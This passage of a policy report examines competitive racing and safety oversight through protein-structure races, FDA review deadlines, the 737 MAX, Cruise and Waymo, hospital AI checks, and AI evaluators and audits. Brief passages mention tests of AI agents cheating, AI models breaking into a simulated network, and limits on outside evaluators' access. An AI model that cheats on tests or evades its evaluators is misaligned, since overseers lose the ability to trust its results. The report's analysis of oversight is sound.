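Scientists may hurry more than the actual reward for winning justifies. In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found 1,611 races in which separate teams had uploaded the same structure before any knew about the others. The second-place papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners, or about 44% of the pair's total. They were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top ten journal, but only 2.6% less likely to be published at all.

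Hill and Stein then surveyed 822 structural biologists, who thought, on average, that a team had a 27% chance of losing a race after submitting a paper but before publishing it, and that the loser would get 59% fewer citations. The actual chance was 3%. Multiplying the chance of losing by the share of citations lost gives an expected loss of about 16% of a paper's citations using the scientists' estimates, but only 0.6% using the data. In the two-firm example, these scientists are like firms that greatly overestimate *b*, the loss from trailing.

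Their fear is more reasonable than this comparison suggests, for two reasons. Losing a race also harms a career, since the losers' later work received 20% fewer citations than the winners'. The chance of losing at such a late stage may be low partly because scientists hurry. A team that slowed down while its rivals did not would face a higher risk.

Later teams uploaded better versions of many structures, which closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But a better version usually requires a new experiment. Suppose a careful team needs a year to produce a structure sharp enough for designing drugs, while a hurried team produces a blurrier one in six months. If another team then spends a year producing the sharp version, the two teams have done 18 months of work to get what the careful team could have delivered in 12. At about $120,000 per structure,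 Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion in total since 1971.

### Faster drug reviews

A drug company cannot release a medicine early to beat a rival, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve it first. Commercial pressure therefore falls on the regulator. By the early 1990s drug companies and patient groups were complaining that the FDA took too long, and in 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies would pay fees that allowed the FDA to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA would aim to finish nine out of ten reviews within six months for drugs that promised a major improvement and within twelve months (later ten) for the rest.

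The law is the closest thing to a large test of giving a regulator more capacity. *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the fees had paid for more reviewers and that approval times had fallen for both kinds of drug. So strengthening oversight does not have to slow it down.

The FDA's user fees are a poor test of the effect of added capacity alone, because the money came with deadlines. The Cato Institute's *How Have User Fees Affected FDA* describes a dispute over whether reviews became faster because the FDA had more resources or because the fees gave it new reasons to please the companies that paid them. GAO also found that the user-fee law had contributed to heavier workloads, more resignations and less training among reviewers. These findings don't suggest that the agency had spare staff.

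The law's effect on safety is less clear. GAO found that the FDA and drug companies had withdrawn a higher percentage of drugs for safety reasons since the law, but the size of the increase depended on which years it compared. According to BioCentury's *GAO reports on PDUFA* (2002), the FDA objected that the increase appeared only in one four-year period and that there were too few withdrawals to support a conclusion. A later study, reported in Pharma Manufacturing's *Study Suggests That PDUFA's Expedited Process Encourages Approval of Dangerous Drugs*, found that 26.7% of drugs approved after the law were withdrawn or received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it. Half of the black-box warnings came after a drug had been on sale for 12 years, so an early comparison would have missed many of them. But doctors and officials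 may also have become better at spotting side effects, which would raise the figure for drugs approved after the law even if reviews had not become worse.

Patients may have gained overall from faster drug reviews, even if those reviews let more dangerous drugs through. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that quicker access to new drugs saved between 180,000 and 310,000 years of life, while the drugs later withdrawn took at most about 56,000. The gain was therefore at least three times the loss. The upper limit on the loss assumes that the law that sped up reviews was to blame for every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. It leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings, though, so the true harm could be greater.

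### Approvals just before a deadline

The FDA's review deadlines may have been more dangerous than the speed of review. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that under the six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the law imposed the deadline, approvals did not cluster in the sixth month.

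Carpenter and colleagues attribute the rush to what the FDA stood to lose by missing deadlines. If it missed too many, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its staff, and everyone could see when it missed one. The consequences of a careless approval, by contrast, are uncertain and may take years to appear. Once a deadline had passed, the FDA had much less reason to hurry, because the drug no longer counted towards its target.

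Among drugs the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007, the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high for those approved in the last two months before a deadline as for other drugs, and the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high.

These ratios rest on few drugs and disputed data. Carpenter had published a similar result in March 2008, and the FDA pointed out mistakes in it. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he admitted leaving out several warnings but said the FDA's records had errors too. In his corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others (about 11). Moving three or four of these drugs from one group to the other would change the result considerably.

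Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the longer study too, in *Time Enough for Safety*. After correcting what they considered clear errors and adding other factors that could affect safety, they found that the link between approvals just before deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had a reason to defend the agency, but the criticism is plausible because so few drugs were withdrawn. The evidence that approvals cluster before deadlines is much stronger than the evidence that this clustering caused harm.

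Regulators also hurry without a legal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Patients who take drugs approved in these periods suffer more hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths. *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* (Becker's Hospital Review) notes that the deadlines in the 1992 law did not explain this pattern. Officials who hurry to finish work before a holiday are not competing with anyone, so a cluster of hurried decisions is not in itself a sign of a race.

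Carpenter, quoted in Psychiatric Times, recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines". He and his colleagues expected this to keep reviews just as quick with less risk to patients. The 1992 law introduced additional staff and deadlines together, so its results cannot confirm this.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus began offering the A320neo, a version of its most popular aircraft with engines that burned less fuel. The following July, American Airlines, which had long bought from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but within weeks it committed to fitting new engines to its 737 instead. Airlines keep aircraft for decades and train their pilots to fly them, so a manufacturer that loses an order can lose the customer for a generation. Boeing could no longer be first to offer a more efficient version of its aircraft,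 so it was trying to limit its losses from being late.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input and relied on a single sensor. Faulty readings from that sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

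The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. Its final report, published in September 2020, attributed the aircraft's failures to pressure to keep up with Airbus, Boeing's mistaken assumptions about the flight-control software MCAS, Boeing's concealment of information, and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Some of that pressure concerned price more than time. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the new model. The promise gave Boeing a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change, and an extra year to finish the aircraft would not have removed that reason.

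The FAA relied on the manufacturer's employees to check most of the design. American law allows it to delegate much of this work to them, and they act on its behalf while the manufacturer pays them. Delegation gives a regulator access to far more engineers than it could hire, and they know the aircraft well. But they also work for managers with a schedule to meet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

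Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials who should have examined the change did not know about it. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, concluded that the FAA had not known enough about how the system worked and questioned whether it had enough specialists to supervise the work it had delegated.

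After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not correct the fault. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The FAA already had the information and authority to ground the aircraft, but did not do so until after the second crash, in Ethiopia.

Boeing also had good reason to fear the consequences of a crash. American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and in January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. Compensation to airlines and cancelled orders cost it much more. But only the cost a company expects beforehand can deter it. If managers believe a shortcut has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $20 billion disaster, they will count it as a $20 million cost, less than the list price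 of a single 737.

Airbus faced the same competition, and its A320neo has had no comparable design failure, so competition alone did not make the 737 MAX disaster inevitable. But Airbus moved first, so it may have been under less pressure. The 737 MAX shows how a company can respond when trailing a rival means large losses and its regulator relies on it for information, but one case cannot show how often companies respond that way.

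### Cruise and Waymo

Self-driving taxis allow a closer comparison because two companies, General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo, competed in the same city under the same rules. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission allowed both companies to sell rides across San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet.

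On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what they could do. It also said Cruise had not at first shown it the part of the video showing the car dragging her.

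Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to a fine of $500,000. A month later General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its taxi service. Losing its permits, and the trust it needed to get them back, harmed Cruise much more than the fine did.

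Waymo kept its permits and expanded to other cities. Researchers led by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano (2025) compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving on similar roads and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in that result, but American companies must report self-driving car crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check much of the data.

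Waymo has had failures too. In December 2025 it recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and federal safety officials opened an investigation. Waymo can correct a fault across its whole fleet with a software update, so such failures are easier to fix than a defect in an aircraft.

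Cruise and Waymo faced the same regulators and largely the same customers, so competition did not force them to act alike. Being early also gained Cruise little, because its permit did not exclude Waymo and passengers can easily keep both apps on their phones. But the comparison does not prove that Waymo did better because it was cautious. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, four years before Cruise existed, and had a wealthy parent company that could wait for a profit. A company with a long lead can be more patient, as several of the models of racing predict.

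California's regulators had less expertise than the companies they supervised and depended on them for evidence. But they oversaw a limited number of cars in known places and could stop a service within weeks. That power made concealment very damaging to a company once regulators discovered it.

### What carries over to AI

The protein evidence applies most directly to AI developers' beliefs. Scientists plan to hurry when they expect a rival, and they greatly overestimate how much losing the race will hurt them. AI executives could be making the same mistake. Customers on OpenRouter rarely left a developer in the first weeks after a rival's release, but nobody has compared what executives expect to lose from a late release with what they actually lose. If executives overestimate the loss, accurate figures could help to end a race that depends on expectations, at little cost. The figures would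 help less if AI customers favor the first seller more strongly than scientists favor the first paper.

Measuring quality does not by itself stop people from rushing. Anyone can look up the quality of a protein structure, but scientists still rushed their work because most of the extra credit went to whoever published first. Measurement helps when rewards depend on the measured result, as when a regulator can withdraw a permit from a taxi company whose cars crash too often. Tests of how often AI agents cheat could help in a similar way if buyers used the results to choose a supplier.

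Rare harms are hard to judge, both for buyers of AI models and in industries with good data. Road accidents in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would cause fewer than one death on average over 56.7 million miles. Waymo's record over that distance can therefore show that its cars injure fewer people, but it provides almost no evidence about deaths.

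Mistakes in AI also vary more in how reversible they are than those in these industries. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX and took Cruise's cars off the road within days of deciding to, and a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers just as quickly. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, even if someone discovers a danger after release. Fixing mistakes afterwards eventually repaired most of the rushed protein structures, but it suits a chatbot with an irritating fault much better than a downloadable model that can help someone make a weapon.

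Aircraft makers, drug companies and taxi operators know roughly who will pay if their product kills someone. Courts have had much less time to settle this for AI, where a harm may involve the developer, the company that adopted the model and the person who gave it instructions. This uncertainty probably keeps *L* lower for AI developers. But Boeing's managers took their risks under some of the best-established liability rules in any industry, so clearer rules might not be enough to stop AI developers rushing.

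The other difference is that the FDA, the FAA and California's DMV could refuse permission before a product reached the public. American AI developers don't need permission to release a model, so a government that wanted similar powers, for example through approval in stages, would have to create them. The drug reviews suggest that the government should pay for enough examiners before it sets them a deadline. Boeing's history shows the risk of using examiners employed by the company under review. The outside auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire will have a milder conflict of interest, since the companies choose and pay them.

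## Who has the capacity to govern AI, and whether it slows deployment

People disagree about whether governance capacity slows deployment. Some see every review board and safety test as a delay that makes a careful firm lose customers. Others argue that a firm that can check an AI system quickly and well deploys it sooner, because its managers understand the system, and has fewer failures to fix afterwards. The FDA reviewed drugs faster after it added staff, which fits the second view, but the deadlines introduced with the extra staff may also explain the change.

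As the two-firm example showed, a faster safety test can remove the reason to rush. Suppose a firm loses 20 if it runs a six-month test while its rival rushes, and that this loss is proportional to the delay. An equally good two-month test would reduce the loss to about 7, which is less than the 10 the firm would lose by rushing.

But if only one firm has the better team, its capacity can push a less capable rival to rush. Each month of lead or lag is worth about 3.3, and the slower firm expects its rival to finish testing and release after two months. If the slower firm runs its own six-month test, it releases four months behind and loses about 13. If it skips the test, it releases two months ahead and gains about 7, but the penalty for rushing is 10, so it loses only about 3 overall. The slower firm therefore skips the test, while its rival still does best to run one.

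### Which hospitals check their AI tools

Hospitals are among the best-documented adopters of AI because an American survey covers both whether they use it and whether they check it. Local checks matter because a tool can perform much worse in a new hospital than its maker advertised. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model comes from Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, and it scored 0.63 in an outside test, far below the advertised figure. The score is the chance that the model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

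*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, for example to estimate a patient's chance of returning to hospital. Of these hospitals, 82% had checked at least some of their models for accuracy on their own data, and 71% had checked most or all of them. For bias, 74% had checked at least some of their models, and 57% had checked most or all.

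Only about 3% of hospitals reported no accuracy checks at all, and another 15% answered "don't know". The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, so not knowing is itself a sign of weak oversight.

| Type of hospital (2024) | Use predictive AI | Check most or all models for accuracy | Check most or all for bias | Monitor most or all after launch |
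|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Small | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Large | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Belonging to a hospital system makes a bigger difference than size, perhaps because a system can test a tool once and share the result with all its hospitals. The gap also widened between 2023 and 2024, as the share that checked most or all models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members but fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

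But independent hospitals also adopt less AI. Multiplying the figures in the table shows that about 22% of all independent hospitals used predictive AI without reporting accuracy checks on most of it, compared with 21% of hospitals that belong to a system. Patients are therefore about as likely to encounter unchecked AI in either kind of hospital. Hospitals with less capacity seem to adopt less AI as well as test it less.

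A 2026 review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, attributes weak governance in hospitals to a lack of time, money and trained staff. But it adds that the studies it covers do not establish that these shortages cause the other problems it found.

### Whether checking delays adoption

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) is the closest test of the two claims. It uses the 2024 survey to compare how thoroughly hospitals checked their predictive models with how soon they adopted generative AI, such as software that drafts a doctor's notes. It counts three kinds of check: accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch.

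| Kinds of check on most or all predictive models | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| Three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Each claim fits part of this table. After adjusting for differences such as size, ownership and record supplier, Everson and colleagues found that hospitals with one kind of check were 23 percentage points more likely than those with none to use generative AI or plan to within a year. But among the hospitals that used it or planned to soon, those with all three kinds were 12 percentage points less likely to have started than those with one. Even so, 80% of hospitals with all three kinds either used it or expected to within a year.

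Later figures suggest that any delay was short. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. Excluding tools outside the record system, which the 2024 question did not cover, the figure is 61%. That is slightly above the 56% that in 2024 had either adopted generative AI or planned to. If the thorough hospitals kept to their plans as well as the rest did, their caution delayed them by about a year. The paper did not report on checks, though, so its data cannot confirm this or show whether the thorough hospitals had fewer failures.

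The pattern may also have little to do with checking. In 2024, 49% of hospitals that used Epic's records already had generative AI, compared with 16% of those that used Oracle's. A hospital may adopt a tool mainly because its supplier offers one. For-profit hospitals reported the most checks. Only 6.5% of them already used generative AI, but 51% planned to within a year. Many hospitals belong to chains that can decide for all their members, so decisions by a few chains could account for much of the apparent caution. The adjustment for ownership only partly addresses this problem.

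Money can create such a link too. Suppose there are 100 rich hospitals and 100 poor ones. Of the rich hospitals, 80 check their tools, compared with 20 of the poor ones. Whether or not they check, 60% of rich hospitals and 20% of poor ones adopt early. Overall, 52% of the hospitals that check adopt early, compared with 28% of those that don't. That gap of 24 points is about the size of the one Everson and colleagues found, even though checking made no difference in this example. They adjusted for profit margins, but no survey measures everything that could make a hospital both careful and quick, such as a capable chief executive.

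Surveys by companies that sell AI-governance software are even weaker evidence. The seller profits if readers conclude they need more governance, and the managers most interested in the subject are the most likely to reply. Even an honest survey may not show what caused a failure. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident they could produce a complete record of their AI's activity within 30 days, and 70% reported at least one failed AI pilot. Better records might not have prevented those failures. A failed pilot can also be a sign that governance worked, since pilots are meant to find faults before a full launch. A better test would be to give a randomly chosen half of a group of hospitals free help with checking their AI tools, then compare when each half adopted new ones and how many errors followed.

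Competition might also change what firms do with the capacity they have. Atobishi and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration*, surveyed 245 managers in Saudi Arabia. Firms with greater AI readiness, meaning more money and technical infrastructure for AI, used it more to try out new products and business ideas. This link was stronger where managers reported more competitive pressure. When pressure was one standard deviation above average, firms whose readiness was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on this use, but the difference disappeared when pressure was one standard deviation below average. These figures exclude an indirect effect, in which readiness helps firms spot opportunities that they then use AI to explore.

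Atobishi and Nosratabadi's study suggests that competition prompts firms to use resources that might otherwise sit idle. But "readiness" here means money and equipment, not the ability to test AI or refuse it. Managers rated their own firms at one point in time, and the researchers recruited some of the managers through personal referrals. The study did not measure whether firms under competitive pressure tested their AI less.

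### Recalls of AI medical devices

Makers of AI medical devices can also save time by testing less. Most reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the agency clears a device because it is similar to one already on sale. This process does not require a new trial on patients.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to recall records and found that 60 had been recalled. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press such companies to launch faster, but they did not test this. Public companies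 may also sell more units, which gives more users a chance to notice a fault.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found a similar gap but left more doubt about its cause. Among 903 devices, the recall rate was 7.8% for those without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. Recall rates also differed by device type, at 12.1% for products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported problems had a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges, 1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%, largely overlap.

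If the true difference is only 1.2 percentage points, a recall would have to cost about 80 times as much as a clinical study and the resulting delay combined for the study to pay for itself through fewer first-year recalls. A company could therefore skip a study that patients would want it to run. But neither paper measured how long studies delay a launch, so they cannot show whether a tested device earns more overall. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure, because they happen only when someone notices a fault. A company that monitors its devices well may recall more of them than a careless competitor.

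### Banks and their models

Banks have formal rules for checking models, though the rules are changing. In 2011 American regulators published guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money or break the law because it relies on a faulty model, such as one that scores borrowers. The regulators told banks to have each model tested by people independent of its builders, and to keep monitoring it in use.

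Three agencies replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the new version should matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, previously used a $1 billion threshold, while the other two agencies had none.

The new guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents. The OCC, which supervises national banks, says the three agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use these tools. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that banks must still manage the tools' risks under the general rules. The consultancy KPMG (2026) adds that supervisors will criticise a bank only when weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law, not just for departing from the guidance. Managers may therefore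 have less to fear from supervisors if they overrule the bank's testers, even if the testers are as skilled as before.

These rules describe what banks should do but don't show whether checking slows them down. The change could help researchers find out if they compare FDIC-supervised banks with $1 billion to $30 billion in assets, for which the guidance now matters less, with larger banks, before and after April 2026. If the smaller banks began to adopt new credit models sooner and had no more model failures, the old checks were probably a needless delay, but if their models failed more often, the checks had been useful. The comparison would not cover generative AI, and it would work only if the smaller banks changed how they test.

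### When internal review can stop a release

AI developers employ many people who can find faults in a model, but whether those people can delay its release is less clear. Frimpong (2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*. All four had published principles and formal review systems, but the reviewers had a mostly advisory role. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" for cases where reviewers keep their formal role but lose influence because deadlines shorten, several departments share responsibility, or nobody has to act on their objections.

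The study describes this problem better than it shows that competition causes it. Frimpong worked alone from public documents, without interviews, and chose companies partly because they had known disputes over ethics or governance, so the sample was bound to contain disputes. It also includes no company that faced little competition. Frimpong found less evidence of conflict at Microsoft but still treated the company as an example of good governance under strain, so it is unclear what evidence would have counted against the theory.

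A review team's authority to block a release can matter more than its skill at finding faults. Suppose one team finds the serious faults in nine out of ten faulty releases, but managers follow its advice only a third of the time. It stops three of the ten. A team that finds the faults in only half of them but can block a release stops five. Adding researchers would barely help the first team, because it already finds nearly all the faults.

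Some internal reviewers have the formal power to delay a release. OpenAI said in September 2024 that a safety committee of its board could do so. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a bad test result can stop a launch, at least when the fault makes the product worse for customers. A harder case would be a model that customers would love but that reviewers thought could help someone build a weapon.

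Rivals could also pool their capacity. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists options including joint safety tests, shared incident reports and pooled computing power, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already run a pilot evaluating each other's models. Joint testing would help most when one firm tests much faster than another, because the slower firm is the one with a reason to skip testing. But competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output, and a joint promise to delay releases might look like such an agreement. Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit could deter companies from cooperating, even if they would win.

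### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators need access as well as skill. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers. At the next, they can see some of its internal workings, and at the highest, they can examine it fully and train it further. Evaluators with less access are more likely to miss a dangerous ability that ordinary questions do not reveal. Greater access takes up the developer's staff time, and evaluators who work with several developers could pass one company's methods to another.

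Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

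Embedded evaluators could make testing better and quicker. If a test takes four weeks but evaluators can do three weeks of the work on earlier versions, testing the finished model takes only one more week. They would save less time if the developer changed the model substantially at the end, because they would have to repeat some of their work.

Anthropic likened the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The two groups have similar access, but bank examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, while METR can only report what it finds.

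Publishing an evaluator's findings can still put pressure on a company. In November, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research had accelerated. On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expectations for future models, not observations of current ones, so METR's finding may not have been the reason. An evaluator's influence is hard to measure when a company can give other reasons for its decisions.

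### National AI institutes

Governments have also built teams to test AI. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after an initial investment of £100 million in a government taskforce, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. By then it had more than 100 technical staff. The American institute started with much less money, with Congress allowing up to $10 million for it in 2024. In August of that year it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release, and in 2025 the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers gave both institutes access voluntarily, and neither institute began with the power to block a release.

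The British institute has the skill to find serious dangers. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute tested them with safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real attack could be harder.

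The institute said its result supported OpenAI's own rating of the models' hacking ability as "Critical", but it published the finding on December 1, after GPT-6.2 Astra had gone on sale. Independent checks of a company's ratings are valuable to the public, but OpenAI still decided whether its safeguards were good enough to sell the model.

Skilled staff also need time. The British institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Hiring more testers would be of limited help in such a short period, because some work has to happen in sequence, such as designing a new test after an unexpected result.

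A public institute could still reduce the pressure on a firm whose rival has better testing. If the institute tested both firms' models in two months, neither would fall four months behind by waiting. It would need enough staff to test several models at once. With only one team, the second firm in the queue would wait four months and again have a reason to skip the test.

### The White House Accord

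Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The accord relies mainly on the companies' own capacity to govern AI. Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

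Auditors could therefore start work a month before those standards exist. Until then, they may be able to check only whether a company follows its own rules, however weak those are. The companies also have the same four weeks to find qualified people, and few organisations have the experience. METR already works inside two of the six companies. To meet the deadline, companies may sign contracts by New Year that lead to little scrutiny.

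Because the accord is voluntary, a company that receives a bad audit can decide whether to delay its AI model. The accord does not slow the race in Gan's model, but auditors could still affect a release by raising the cost of rushing, *L*. If an AI model harmed someone, an auditor's written warning that managers had ignored could be strong evidence against the company in court.

The same risk gives companies a reason to prefer auditors who ask narrow questions or put little in writing. The usefulness of an audit depends largely on whether auditors can choose what to examine, publish their findings, and keep their role after a bad report. Without these protections, an auditor who finds a serious problem may be able to report it only to the managers who want to release the model.

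## When to regulate

A government that wants to influence AI deployment has to decide when to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why this is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

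Britain's red flag law of 1865, which made someone walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle, is a common example of regulating too early. AEI, an American think tank, argues that such laws kept people from learning how fast the vehicles could go, so people did not get out of the way in time after the laws ended. Regulation could come too late in schools. If language models turn out to harm pupils' learning, it may by then be impossible to remove the models.

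*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that regulators of new technologies start with modest rules by default and revise them as evidence arrives. This works only if the evidence arrives before the product is too entrenched to change, so economists have studied how the best time to regulate depends on how people learn about harm.

### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology is harmful, but each year without a disaster makes harm less likely. If it does turn out to be harmful, some of the sectors that have already adopted it cannot switch back.

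In their numerical example, AI initially has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is, the harm takes 20 years on average to appear, costs each affected sector one to five times its output, and leaves half of the sectors that use AI unable to switch back to the old technology. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The table shows the results of their formula for two rates of AI improvement.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that AI is harmful | Sectors that should use AI if it improves 2.6% a year | If it improves 3.8% a year |
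|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Adoption should start slowly and then accelerate. After the first few decades, it should be slower for the technology that improves faster, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and its benefits lie further in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The second reason is strong here partly because 3.8% is so close to the 4% rate at which the model discounts the future. The example is therefore better evidence for gradual adoption than for any particular number of decades.

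This result depends on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back to the old technology, each should adopt AI as soon as AI was more productive. When harm is small compared with what AI produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

Unregulated firms adopt AI too early because they ignore some of the harm to others. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could damage democracy while making money for social media companies. A single tax on AI use would slow adoption in every sector but could not correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can do better than not regulating by barring AI from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allowing it elsewhere.

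### Learning from use

In that model, evidence arrives with time, even if nobody uses AI. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harm becomes visible only when people use the technology.

In an invented example, full use of AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but also causes damage of 40 in each if AI is harmful. If the chance of harm is 28%, the expected damage is 11.2 per period, so a government that could learn nothing would not allow AI. But if full use in the first period would reveal any harm, and the government could then withdraw AI, allowing it immediately is better. The government would expect to lose 1.2 in the first period but gain 7.2 in the second, because there is a 72% chance that AI is safe and brings a benefit of 10.

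The table shows how much AI use the government should allow in the first period, at a 20% and a 28% chance of harm. The laboratory is assumed to detect a harmful technology half the time.

| | Harm appears only in use | Laboratory can find harm |
|---|---|---|
| Government can withdraw AI | Full use at both 20% and 28% | Full use at 20%, none at 28% |
| Government cannot withdraw AI | 67% of full use at 20%, 43% at 28% | None at either |

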